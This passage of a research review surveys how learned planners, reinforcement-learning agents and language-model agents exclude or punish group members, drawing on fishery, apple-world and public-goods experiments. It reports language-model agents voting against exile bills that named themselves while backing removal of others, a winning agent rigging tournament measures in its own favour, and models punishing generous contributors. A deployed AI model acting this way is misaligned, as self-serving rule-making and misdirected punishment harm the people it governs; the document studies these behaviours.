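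The method gave the right answer on the hand-made rules. The regression put nearly all the weight on the player's previous return under the proportional rule, and showed the same pattern more weakly under the mixed and equal rules. Under the learned rule, the strongest relationship was with the return in the same round, which the player chose only after seeing the offer. Koster and colleagues concluded that the planner's offers were influencing the players more than the players were influencing the offers.

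The result shows that the learned rule is not a version of the proportional one. It is weaker evidence of coaxing, because players can only return flowers they have received. If a planner picked its offers at random and players always returned 60% of what they got, each offer would determine the return in the same round and have no relationship with the returns in other rounds. The regression would then peak in the same place as it did for the learned rule, even though random offers don't coax anyone.

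To test coaxing better, an experimenter could bring back some excluded players with large offers and others with small ones, chosen at random, and compare the fraction of the offer that each group returned. If generosity works, players who received large offers should return a larger fraction, in that round or later ones. Comparing fractions removes the purely mechanical link between the size of an offer and the amount returned.

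The regression also gives one set of weights for the whole game. A planner that ignores past returns when the field is full and follows them closely when it is nearly empty would appear moderately responsive throughout, which is wrong in both cases. Running the regression separately for low and high pools would reveal the difference. The next method showed that this concern applies to the flower-field planner.

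### Giving the planner a false pool level

In Experiment 1, the learned rule made more equal offers when the pool was large and more unequal ones when it was small. But the planner might have been reacting only to free riding, not to the size of the pool, since pools tend to run low when people free ride by returning little.

Koster and colleagues separated the two with an experiment on the planner. In games with virtual players, they multiplied the planner's pool-level input by a number between 0.1 and 6, then measured the inequality of its offers with the Gini coefficient. When the reading was 90% below the true level, the planner divided the flowers about as unequally as the proportional rule does. When the reading was too high, it divided them more equally.

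The Gini coefficient of the offers was a sensible measure here, despite its problems after a collapse, because it depends only on how the planner splits what it hands out. Counting exclusions would have exaggerated the effect of scarcity, since even a steady 2% share drops below one flower when the pool is small.

A weakness of false inputs is that they can describe situations that could never occur. Suppose all four players received 50 flowers in the last round and returned 40 each. The 160 returned flowers grow to more than 200, so the pool must be full. If the planner then receives a pool level of 20, its inputs contradict each other in a way that never happened in training. Similarly, multiplying a full pool by 6 gives 1,200 flowers, but no pool in training held more than 200. The network's response to such a number may have little to do with how it treats real abundance.

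Researchers who study video-game agents have run into the same difficulty. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from Ms. Pac-Man, in which a method generated an artificial screen to show what would have made the agent move left instead of right. The explanation was unconvincing because the Ms. Pac-Man character did not appear on the screen.

The two kinds of evidence about the flower-field planner make up for each other's weaknesses. The human games contain only situations that really happened, but they don't separate scarcity from free riding. The false readings do, although some of them are impossible. Both indicate that the planner is harsher when the pool is low, so that conclusion is fairly secure. The exact relationship between pool size and harshness is less certain, especially above the pool's true maximum.

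Koster and colleagues compare this behaviour to the economist Simon Kuznets's theory that countries become more equal as their economies develop. For players, it means the penalty for the same act depends on what everyone else has done. Someone who returns little may go unpunished while the others keep the field full, but is much more likely to lose access after they have run it down. A person with little to give is therefore most at risk when other people have already taken too much.

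### Asking what would have changed one decision

These methods all describe the rule in general, but a person whom the planner has excluded is more likely to want to know what they could have done differently. To answer that, *STACHE* (2025), a method for explaining the decisions of trained agents, searches for the smallest change to the situation that would have led to a different decision. It also maps which nearby situations would have led to the same decision, to show how stable the decision was.

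Nobody has reported using the method on the flower-field planner, but it would be straightforward to try because the one-flower threshold turns each offer into a yes-or-no decision. The planner always produces the same offers from the same inputs, so an investigator with a copy could replay the game up to the exclusion, raise the player's last return one flower at a time, and see when the offer reaches one flower. The replay would have to start from the first round because the planner has memory. The investigator would also need to add 1.4 flowers to the pool for every extra flower returned, up to the maximum of 200, to avoid creating another impossible situation.

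Under the proportional rule, the smallest return that would have kept an excluded player in is always one flower. Under the learned rule, it could be different for every exclusion. If no return would have kept the player in, the planner was not punishing what the player did in that round. Checking for this would be a good way to examine the exclusions that followed sizable returns.

### Fitting a simple formula

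Another approach is to look for a formula that closely matches the network's offers. Oin and colleagues did this for their network planner, after testing it with false inputs much as Koster and colleagues had. They took 40,000 of its decisions about dividing a local pool and described each as a mixture of equal sharing, proportional sharing and a payment to the player at the centre of the group. They then sorted the groups into 14 bands by average savings and averaged the mixtures in each band.

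In the poorest band, the mixture was 55% proportional and 40% equal. In the next band up, it was 95% proportional, and the proportional part stayed above 86% in all the others. A formula like this is much easier to discuss than a network, and someone could object to the 40% or propose a different number.

The formula is least accurate for the poorest players, who most need an accurate description. In the poorest band, it missed each player's share by an average of 7 percentage points, about a third of the 20% average share in a group of five. In nearly all the other bands, the error was below 1 point. The overall average error was also below 1 point, so the problem is visible only when the bands are examined separately.

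The problem is different in the richest bands, where all the members of a group contribute about the same amount. Equal and proportional sharing then give nearly identical results, so the rule the planner is using can't be identified by analyzing its decisions, and the exact percentages for those bands mean little. The same would be true of the flower-field planner in rounds when all four players return similar amounts. To find out how a rule treats unequal contributors, an investigator needs rounds with unequal contributions, and may have to create them.

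Oin and colleagues also grouped players by how many neighbours they had, then compared what the players in each group received with what the equal and proportional rules would have given them. On networks where a few players had many neighbours and most had few, the planner gave poorly connected players considerably more than equal division would have, and well-connected players much less. Both groups received close to their proportional amounts. An average over all the players would have hidden this difference. Investigators could make the same comparison using any other characteristic they have recorded.

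A description of a planner may hold only under the conditions tested. Oin and colleagues trained theirs on 200-step games with a fixed collection of networks. When they ran it for 20,000 steps on new networks, it started well on all of them, but on two of the four types of network, cooperation and savings later declined and inequality rose sharply. A 200-step test would have missed most of this. Experiment 1 stopped at 40 rounds, so we cannot tell from its logs whether the flower-field planner would have stayed as forgiving in a longer game.

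## How exclusion arises among agents that learn on their own

The flower-field planner's designers put it in charge of who received what, though nobody told it to exclude people. Exclusion can also appear in groups with no planner, vote or written rule, where each agent learns only to increase its own reward. Perolat and colleagues showed this in 2017 in their apple world.

### The apple world and its beam

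Twelve agents share a map in episodes of 1,000 steps. At each step, an empty spot regrows its apple with a probability of 10% if more than four apples are nearby, 5% if there are three or four, 1% if there are one or two, and zero if there are none. Picking a patch down to one or two apples therefore cuts the regrowth rate of each empty spot to a tenth of its maximum.

A hit from the beam removes the target for 25 steps, during which it can't collect apples. The hit doesn't directly change either agent's score, and aiming and firing take time that the shooter could have spent harvesting.

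An agent's own score is a poor guide to how such a group is doing, so the team tracked four measures for the whole group:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Apples collected by all the agents, per step |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' totals |
| Sustainability | The average step at which agents collect their apples |
| Peace | The average number of agents in play, out of 12 |

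Sustainability is about 500 if agents harvest steadily for the whole episode, and about 250 if they harvest steadily but strip the map by step 500. Peace measures total exclusion but does not show which agents are excluded.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents harvested poorly and apples stayed plentiful. The agents found no benefit in using the beam and soon stopped, so peace rose.

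The agents then all became so skilled at harvesting that nearly every one was worse off. In a typical episode at the worst point, they stripped the map after about 500 steps and collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

Recovery began around episode 1,500, when agents learned that removing a rival from a nearly bare patch left more apples for themselves. They gradually began to fire the beam when apples were more abundant too. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose back to slightly above their original levels. When the team disabled the beam, agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended, and sustainability stayed considerably lower.

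The beam saved the apples by reducing the number of agents harvesting them. Suppose the agents hit one another 160 times in an episode, and each hit takes away 25 steps of harvesting. The agents then lose 4,000 of a possible 12,000 steps, so the apples have to support an average of eight harvesters instead of twelve. This reduces the pressure on the apples whether the hits land on the greediest agents, the most careful ones or everyone equally.

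The agents had almost no way to single out the worst offenders, because each one saw all the others in the same red and picked its action from the current image alone. It could react to where another agent was standing, but not to what that agent had done 50 steps earlier. A recovering stock is therefore not evidence that a group is excluding the right members.

Agents that profit from removing others tend to do it too much. Late in training, an agent that used the beam earned more than one that did not, no matter how many others used it. All twelve agents therefore had an incentive to fire, although the group would have collected the most if seven of them had refrained.

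### Territories and the advantage of learning first

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It learned to occupy a small part of the map and drive the others out. It harvested sustainably there and collected more apples than the others, who stripped most of the remaining map.

All twelve agents used the same learning algorithm, and when Perolat and colleagues trained an agent alone on a small map, it learned to harvest sustainably. The eleven agents shut out by the one with the beam had no reason to spare an apple that another outsider would take. They looked like reckless free riders partly because they had been crowded together on land that no agent could protect.

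The team then gave every agent the beam again and built walls that divided the map into regions. Inequality was greatest where each region had only one entrance, because one agent could guard it. The effect of a hit lasts only 25 steps, but an agent can keep others out for much longer by firing at any that approach the entrance.

The first agent to learn how to do this took most of the apples for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded when the four regions were equally rich, but the others never caught up when one region grew apples faster. Learning first brought no such advantage when the map had extra entrances or no walls. All the agents had the same abilities, so the lasting inequality came from a small difference in timing and from the shape of the map.

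### Attempts to repeat the result

The collapse has been easier to reproduce than the recovery. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) trained agents in the same kind of game with two algorithms. With deep Q-learning, which Perolat and colleagues had used, they saw both the collapse and the recovery, though they report only a single run. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), now a more common choice, they saw the collapse but no recovery, even after prolonged training and with different settings. This may be because PPO learns only from recent behaviour, so once every agent is greedy, the training data contain little but greedy behaviour.

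*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes a version with two rooms, each with a single entrance that an agent could defend. PPO agents that each learned from their own reward scored 71 there, while agents that all received the group's total as their reward scored 338. The self-interested agents scored about as poorly with two entrances to each room (69) or no rooms (67), so the chance to exclude others did not stop them from depleting the apples.

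Two differences could explain this. In the team's main training runs, all the agents shared one network, so none could learn to guard an entrance before the rest. A hit also makes the target reappear elsewhere, which may protect the apples less than removing the target for 25 steps would. Still, anyone who cites the 2017 result as proof that exclusion solves the problem should add that the result may depend on the learning algorithm.

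Rewarding agents for the group's success does not guarantee equality either. Caftory and colleagues also trained a network on comparisons between whole episodes to score each agent's actions, and used those scores as the agents' rewards. When the comparisons counted only the total harvest, agents escaped the collapse, but equality steadily fell in one of the two versions tested. Equality stayed high in both versions when the comparisons used efficiency multiplied by equality. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) instead made each agent's reward depend on the others' rewards and on how equal the rewards were. These agents earned more in total than self-interested ones, and their earnings were more equal.

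### Rewards for punishing

In the apple world, removing a rival benefits an agent because it leaves the rival's apples behind. When punishing only leaves the punisher worse off, as with most fines, agents have little reason to learn it. Researchers often solve this by adding a reward for punishment, which gives agents a new reason to be harsh.

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) compared two such rewards. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When one agent punished another, the punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3. If the target had defected, the punisher got back 7 points in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2.

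Agents never learned to punish defectors when doing so lost them points, and cooperation failed. This happened even when agents could choose partners by reputation and punishing a defector improved the punisher's reputation. When punishing defectors gained them points, cooperation spread in every arrangement tested.

In the profitable version, agents also punished cooperators. In groups where partners could punish each other, agents punished many cooperators for about the first 140 episodes, which discouraged cooperation. They then learned to punish only defectors, and cooperation rose rapidly from about episode 350. In groups where outsiders did the punishing, cooperation came sooner, but they kept punishing some cooperators to the end. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors disappeared before all the agents had learned whom to punish. If so, the agents still learning had few defectors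 left to learn from.

Agents can also learn whom to punish by watching the group. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave every agent access to a record of who had punished whom and in what situation. Each agent trained a classifier, a network that predicted whether the group would punish what the agent saw. The agent received a bonus for punishing when the classifier predicted punishment and a penalty for punishing when it did not. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the bonus.

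One of the test games has sixteen agents and three colours of berry. Berries of each colour grow faster when there are more of that colour, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Half the agents prefer red berries, half prefer green, and none prefers blue. Agents can hit each other. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. If the target is hit again while marked, it loses 10 points and is removed for another 25 steps.

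Groups using the method planted more uniformly and earned more. The benefit came from a change in which agents were hit as punishment. The total number of hits was about the same as without the method, and in a second game, about cleaning a polluted river, it went up.

Each group's norm came to forbid whatever the group happened to punish early on. Some groups settled on blue berries and punished agents that planted anything else, although every agent would have preferred red or green. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

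The researchers also had to stop the classifiers from learning partway through training. When the classifiers kept learning, earnings rose sharply and then fell. One possible explanation is that once most agents cooperated, most of the remaining hits were random shots at cooperators, and the classifiers learned from these to classify cooperators as deserving punishment. Another is that the classifiers lost the ability to recognize free riding after it became rare.

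A bonus for punishing can also keep agents from learning to play the game itself. In the Coin Game, two agents, each assigned a colour, collect coins of both colours. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, tried a norm-learning method of this type in the game. Both agents ended up punishing every action, because that earned the bonus, and neither learned to collect coins. With only two agents, the "group" verdicts that each agent learns to predict reflect little more than the pair's own habit of punishing.

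### Punishing whatever lowers one's own reward

Tang and colleagues designed a method without a bonus. Each agent first trains a detector, a network that learns which of another agent's actions would most reduce the reward of the agent training it. The detector gives each possible action a probability, and the method counts an action as defection if its probability is above an even share, which is 25% when there are four possible actions.

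The fine depends on how harmful the detector rates the action, up to a maximum of δ. An agent also punishes less often if its target keeps defecting at the same rate despite earlier fines. The punisher loses some reward each time, but the method makes it punish automatically. This avoids the problem Dasgupta and Musolesi found, that agents would not learn to punish at a loss, but leaves unclear why a self-interested agent would accept the arrangement.

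The team worked out how large the fine must be in a public goods game with five agents, each with 1 unit, and a multiplier of 3. An agent that contributes gives up 1 unit and gets 3/5 = 0.6 of it back. An agent that keeps its unit pays a fine of δ to each of the four others' punishments, or 4δ in total. The gain from contributing rather than defecting is therefore

0.6 − 1 + 4δ,

which is positive only if δ is greater than 0.1. The cost of punishing others drops out because an agent pays it whether or not it contributes.

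In simulations, a fine of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every punishment cost tested, up to 1.4. A fine of 0.2 did so only when the cost was 0.4 or less, so a fine above the theoretical threshold is not always enough for agents that are still learning. Tang and colleagues used a fine of 0.7 in their main runs of this game, more than twice the 0.3 that was enough in their own tests.

To see which parts of the method matter, the team removed them one at a time. The four test games were the Coin Game, a game about clearing snow that blocks everyone, a hunt that needs at least two hunters, and a foraging game in which some agents can take forbidden berries at the others' expense. The scores are the group's total reward before fines and costs:

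| Version | Coin Game | Snow clearing | Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.63 | 119.62 | 18.96 | 439.28 |
| Untrained detector | 0.01 | 31.80 | 0.01 | 60.65 |
| No reduction in how often agents punish | 24.62 | 119.46 | 18.96 | 438.76 |

Punishment by an untrained detector is close to arbitrary, and the group gained little or nothing from it. Reducing the frequency of punishment made almost no difference to the scores because the other agents were also learning and soon stopped defecting. The reduction mattered more against programs with fixed behaviour. An agent using the full method gradually stopped wasting its own reward on punishing a program that always defected, whereas an agent without the reduction kept punishing it.

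The detector's definition of defection means nobody has to list the forbidden acts, but whether an act counts as defection depends on which agent is observing it. Even an agent that harvests carefully lowers another's reward when it takes an apple the other was about to take. Tang and colleagues did not test their method in the apple world, so it is unknown how often it would misclassify competition as defection there.

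### Agents that cannot help

A definition based on harm to the observer is also a problem for agents with little to give. In a variant of the public goods game, agents could contribute nothing, 0.1, 0.2 or the full unit. Those that gave 0.1 were fined 79% of the maximum, and those that gave 0.2 were fined 70%. Tang and colleagues present this as proportionate punishment, which it is if every agent could have given the full unit, as all of theirs could.

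Suppose instead that one agent holds only 0.2 units and the detector does not have this information. Four other agents contribute 1 unit each and always punish defection, with the maximum fine of 0.7 from the standard game:

| Agent | Holds | Gives | Share of the fund | Total fines | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could give more | 1 | 0.2 | 2.52 | 1.96 | 1.36 |
| Gives everything it has | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.52 | 1.96 | 0.56 |
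| Has nothing to give | 0 | 0 | 2.40 | 2.80 | −0.40 |

The agent that gave everything pays the same fines as the one that held back 80%, and ends up with less than half as much. The agent with nothing loses more in fines than it receives from the fund, so it would be better off outside the group.

The definition itself does not require this outcome. The detector's training objective favours harmful actions but adds a bonus for spreading probability across the options. In the ideal solution, each action's probability is proportional to

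exp(−*r* / *β*),

where *r* is the observer's reward after that action and *β* is the weight on the bonus. If an agent has nothing to give, all its choices leave the observer with the same reward and get the same probability. None is above the cut-off, so there is no fine. Similarly, an agent that gives all of its 0.2 units has chosen the least harmful option it had and would not be fined.

This would work only if the observer could tell from what it sees how much the other agent holds, and if the training had included agents with little. It would also need a more tolerant cut-off. If an agent has two possible actions and a small error leads the detector to rate them at 51% and 49%, the method counts the 51% action as defection. It then sets the fine by comparing that action's probability with the highest one. Since 51% is the highest, the agent gets the maximum fine, even though the difference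 between the two actions may be only noise.

The reduction in frequency gives some relief. The method treats punishment as effective in the first two periods regardless of what happens. By the method's formula, an agent that never changes its behaviour is certain to be punished for three periods, then faces a probability of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Over ten periods, it can expect to pay about 47% of the fines it would have paid without the reduction. A free rider that refuses to change gets the same reduction as an agent that can't, because the method only responds to whether behaviour changes.

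The agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' study have a simpler version of the same weakness. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats one, so grey agents are typically free riders. But an agent that could not plant would also stay grey. The classifier's only input is a single image, which shows an agent's colour but not the reason for it.

### Leaving a partner

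An agent can also exclude another by refusing to play with it, without using a beam or fine. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments with partner choice, agents learned to pick cooperators almost every time. Defectors could still play, because every agent could choose a partner for ten rounds and the chosen partner could not refuse. Unpopular agents therefore always had a chance to repair their reputations, which many real clubs and markets do not offer.

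An agent could take a long time to repair its reputation. Each act of cooperation raised its reputation by one point and each defection lowered it by one, and old acts counted as much as recent ones. An agent that was unable to cooperate for 50 rounds would need 50 rounds of cooperation to make up for it.

More information about partners does not always help cooperation. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) let 32 agents choose partners based on the partners' recent moves. When agents could see a partner's identity but only its last move, fewer than 30% of interactions ended in mutual cooperation. Defectors used the identities to find agents that always cooperated and to avoid those that retaliated. When agents could see five or ten past moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50%, and knowing identities no longer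 made a clear difference. Partner choice can therefore help others exploit cooperators as well as protect them.

A rule called Out-For-Tat uses even less information. Two agents stay together only if both cooperated in the last round; otherwise, each draws a new partner from the whole population. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) analyses how agents learn under rules of this kind. If one agent cooperates with probability *x* and the other with probability *y*, their partnership survives each round with probability *xy* and lasts 1/(1 − *xy*) rounds on average, provided the game is long enough. Two agents that each cooperate 90% of the time stay together for about 5.3 rounds on average. If one of them cooperates only half the time, the average drops to 1.8.

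Out-For-Tat is much milder than the beam because no agent sits out a round. An unreliable agent does lose the chance of a lasting partnership, and one that fails to cooperate half the time because of bad harvests loses it just as quickly as one that cheats.

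## Exclusion rules written and voted on by language models

The agents in the apple world started from random moves and had no way to state a rule. Agents built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, can write rules, argue about them and vote, so they can decide openly to exclude someone. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let such agents pass laws for a fishery, including laws that remove members.

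### A fishery under its members' own laws

Five agents, all running on the same model, fish a lake for up to 12 rounds. The fish left after each harvest double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 fish a round. An agent that catches fewer must cover the difference from its savings, and if it can't, it starves and leaves the game for good. The lake starts with 100 fish in all three settings, which differ in how far its capacity then falls.

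| Setting | Capacity falls to | Sustainable catch per round | Five agents need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | stays at 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | 56 | 28 | 35 |

Under duress, all five can just survive if they save the early surplus. Under fatal scarcity, the lake can support only four.

After each harvest, the agents talk and can propose laws as short Python programs. A law can cap catches, set penalties, move fish between the agents' accounts and a common treasury, or exile an agent by switching off its membership. A sandbox first runs the law on a copy of the game and rejects it if it breaks the game's basic rules, for example by creating fish from nothing. The agents then read a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects, but not its code, and vote on it. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round.

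Rehm tested eight models, two from each of four families: Claude (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5), GPT-5.4 (Nano and Mini), Mistral (Small 4 and Large 3) and Qwen 3.5 (Flash and 122B). The two Claude models date from autumn 2025, and several of the eight are small, cheap versions, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models. In each setting, each model played five runs, for a total of 40.

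The main measure was whether a run lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, which Rehm calls intact survival. Under abundance, intact survival rose with self-rule from 21 of 40 runs (52.5%) to 30 of 40 (75.0%). This gain was not statistically significant after correction for the study's six comparisons, so it could be due to chance. Under duress, two of 40 runs were intact both with and without self-rule. Under fatal scarcity, no runs were intact without self-rule and one was intact with it.

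Rehm counts exile separately from starvation, so a group can be "intact" even if it has exiled members. In the one intact run under fatal scarcity, the agents had exiled four of the five members. A group could score perfectly on this measure by exiling everyone who was about to starve.

### How agents voted on exile

Across the three settings, the agents made 2,171 valid proposals, most of which fell into four groups:

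| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch cap | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Exile, with the victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Exile under a condition not yet met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Rehm describes exile with a named victim as the second most proposed type, but by these figures it was third. Agents often proposed it but almost never passed it.

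Many of the bills would also have removed more members than a full lake required. Under fatal scarcity, one departure would have lowered the group's needs to the sustainable catch, but 91 of the 118 bills with named victims would have removed at least two members. Only one of those 91 passed. Agents voted for a bill 6% of the time when it would have removed them, and only 18% of the time when it would have spared them.

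Since 98% of exile bills described whom to remove without naming anyone, the models that wrote them learned from the preview whom their own bill would remove. Without extended reasoning, models under fatal scarcity voted for their own bill 66% of the time when the preview named only others, and 19% of the time when it named them. Models can also bias a rule in their own favour beforehand. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents ran a performance tournament, the losers stood down, and the winner had chosen measures that favoured itself.

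Rehm then changed one thing at a time under fatal scarcity:

| Version | Intact runs out of 40 | Exile bills passed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 5 of 147 |
| Majority vote with extended reasoning | 11 | 47 of 156 |
| One agent decides alone | 6 | 32 of 32 |
| Majority vote with 100 fish in the treasury | 11 | 5 of 49 |

Eleven runs stayed intact with extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, and eleven stayed intact with a treasury. The membership had shrunk in all eleven extended-reasoning runs, whereas ten of the eleven treasury runs kept all five agents.

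The treasury worked because its 100 fish could cover the shortage for the whole game. Five agents need 7 more fish a round than the lake can sustainably provide, so the treasury would last 14 rounds. Exile bills fell from 23% of proposals to 6%, and none of the 15 that named a victim passed. But the agents still had to pass a law to hand out the fish, and only three of the eight models ever finished a run with the group intact. Qwen 3.5 Flash did so in all five runs, and Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 in three each.

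### The same removal, now or later

Conditional exile could have passed more often because those bills were better. To check this, Rehm took a real law from one of the runs and changed only when it would take effect and what it would do to the agent it selected. The law applies when the stock falls to a set level. It cuts everyone's catch to the minimum needed to survive, then removes any agent whose last catch and savings add up to less than 7. In the test, one agent had caught 5 fish and the others 7 each, so the law removes the agent that caught the least.

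In one version, the set level was above the current stock, so the removal happened at once and the preview named the victim. In the other, the level was 10 fish, below the current stock, so the preview showed no effects. Rehm paired each version with one that protected the selected agent instead of removing it. The eight models cast about 480 votes on each:

| When the law takes effect | Approval if it removes the agent | Approval if it protects the agent |
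|---|---|---|
| Immediately, with the agent named | 8.3% | 60.1% |
| When the stock falls to 10, with nobody named | 54.7% | 63.0% |

Removing someone instead of protecting them cost the immediate law 52 percentage points of support, but cost the conditional law only 8.

Most of the voters had noticed the removal. When they saw the summary, two-thirds mentioned it in their reasons for voting on the conditional law. When Rehm showed them the full code instead, 80% did. Seeing the code cut support for the conditional law from 74% to 35%, but also for the immediate-removal law from 12% to 4%.

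A follow-up tested the effects of timing and naming separately. An immediate removal passed 15% of the time when the preview gave only the number of agents removed and 9% when it gave the name. A conditional removal passed 55% and 33% of the time, respectively. Delay therefore mattered more than anonymity. Naming the victim of a conditional removal mainly reduced the victim's own support, which fell from 54% to 15%, while other agents' support fell from 56% to 51%.

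Voters have some reason to treat a conditional removal as less serious, because it may never happen. Agents across all the live games passed 66 conditional exile laws, and only 24 were followed by a removal in the same run. But this can't easily explain the votes under fatal scarcity, where the condition is most likely to be met and the conditional removal was still about as popular as its harmless counterpart. Agents may have thought removal was worth it in a crisis, but then they should also have been more willing to pass the immediate version, which got only 18%.

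In a separate test of 5,760 ballots, agents' votes depended heavily on the instructions they received. Agents voted on a law that would immediately remove one named agent, and Rehm added different notes to the prompt. Under fatal scarcity, agents approved their own removal 34% of the time with no note, 91% with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% with a note telling them to put their own survival first. The duty note also endorsed removal and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so Rehm treats 91% as an upper limit.

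When agents voted on removing another agent, procedural requirements lowered approval more than a warning of harm did. Averaged over the three levels of scarcity, 50% of voters approved the removal. Approval fell to 40% when a note stated that the agent would not survive, and to 22.5% when a note required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. Voters reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots whatever the note, so asking agents whether they see a moral problem is a poor way to predict whether they will vote to exclude someone. Because the wording changed approval this much, any report that a model rarely votes for exile should include the prompt.

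### Checking clauses that have not taken effect

A reviewer should find every line of a rule that can end a membership or cut an allocation to zero, including lines whose conditions are not yet met. The reviewer should then simulate the rule over bad rounds and record whom it removes and whether it ever readmits them. Three laws from Rehm's games show what this would catch.

Qwen 3.5 122B agents passed the first law 5–0, with a preview that listed all five as active. The law rechecked membership every round and kept an agent only if its permitted catch plus its savings was at least 7. It also limited each catch to an equal share of the stock. If nobody has savings, all five agents fail the check when the stock drops below 35. The sandbox then restores one, because the game requires at least one member. This is probably what happened two rounds later, when the group lost four members at once.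 A single trial run with a stock of 34 fish would have revealed the problem.

The second law is the one that exiled four agents in the only intact run under majority vote. Its description promises a temporary limit on membership and a fair lottery. The code contains no lottery and never readmits anyone. It ranks agents by time in the game, but all five had joined at the start, so the ranking was a tie and the result came down to their order in a list. The number of agents it keeps is

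(stock − 14) / 7, rounded down, with a minimum of 1.

The law applies only when the stock is below 28, so the result is always 1. Suppose the stock is 20 and the remaining agent catches 7 fish a round. The stock grows to 26, then 38, then 56. After three rounds the lake could support four agents again, but the other three places would stay empty for the rest of the game.

The third law was meant to help the poor by topping up low accounts from the treasury, but its code did not subtract the payment from the treasury's balance. The sandbox cancels any transfer that creates fish, so the law could never pay anyone. It passed its test because no agent was poor enough to trigger it at the time. A reviewer therefore needs to test a rule's safeguards as well as its penalties.

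These checks are much easier for a law written in code than for the flower-field planner, because a reviewer can read the law's conditions and set up situations that meet them. The reviewer should include a situation where a member's catch or savings are low through bad luck, and should share the results with everyone the rule might remove. In Rehm's test, telling voters whom the conditional law would remove reduced approval from 55% to 33%, mostly because the agents at risk changed their votes.

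### Whom language models punish

Rehm's agents voted on laws that applied to the whole group. When language models choose which individuals to punish, they don't reliably pick free riders. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a four-player public goods game with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. These models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Each player received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and each token put into a shared fund returned 0.4 tokens to every player. After seeing the contributions, a player could assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

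Teo estimated how much more punishment players received for each extra token they gave. A positive number means the models punished generous players more.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Extra punishment per extra token given | Change in last-round contribution when punishment was available |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | −2.20 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −2.32 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −1.97 |
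| 14 | 0.41 | −2.18 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.51 |

With the 7-billion-parameter model, a player who gave 20 tokens could expect about 5 more units of punishment than one who gave 10. Only the largest model clearly tended to punish low contributors. Punishment did not raise contributions at any model size. It raised them by about 12 tokens in the human experiments Teo used for comparison.

Revenge, which leads some human free riders to punish contributors, does not explain these results, since models that had just been punished were hardly more or less likely to punish others in the next round. The pattern was also inconsistent. In the first round, the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more, the opposite of its overall tendency, and the results changed considerably with the wording of the prompt. Teo treats the results as a secondary finding that needs replication, but they are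 still a good reason to check whom a model targets before giving it a vote on penalties.

Models can also be too quick to punish small departures from fairness. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared people with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the newest of which date from January 2025. All four models punished unfair splits more often than people did. People punished more when the split was less equal and less when punishing cost more. The models' punishment rate jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and stayed high for less equal splits, and cost affected it less. A model that enforced a group's rules this way would treat a member who gave slightly too little much like one who gave nothing.

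Labels can affect exclusion votes even when they have nothing to do with behaviour. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents voted one another out until a target number remained. The agents ran on up to five recent open-weight models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS. No agent gained by staying or by protecting its own kind. The match between voting blocs and model families, measured from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match), was 0.02 to 0.08 when labels were hidden and 0.55 to 0.76 when they were visible. The blocs followed the labels even after the researchers shuffled them to make them false.

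This measure tracks which agents agreed with one another, so it does not show that blocs mainly expelled outsiders. The game also required the agents to remove someone. Still, hiding the labels is an easy precaution for any group that combines models from different companies.

Rules in ordinary language leave more to the enforcer's judgment than rules in code. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents proposed and voted on a harvesting norm in words, then each decided whom to punish. The seven models tested included Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. In a further test with three models, groups that voted on a norm lasted an average of 27 out of a possible 50 rounds, while groups that neither voted nor learned from their more successful members lasted 16. Voting seems to have helped. However, no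 fixed threshold defined a violation, so one agent could punish a harvest that another considered acceptable.

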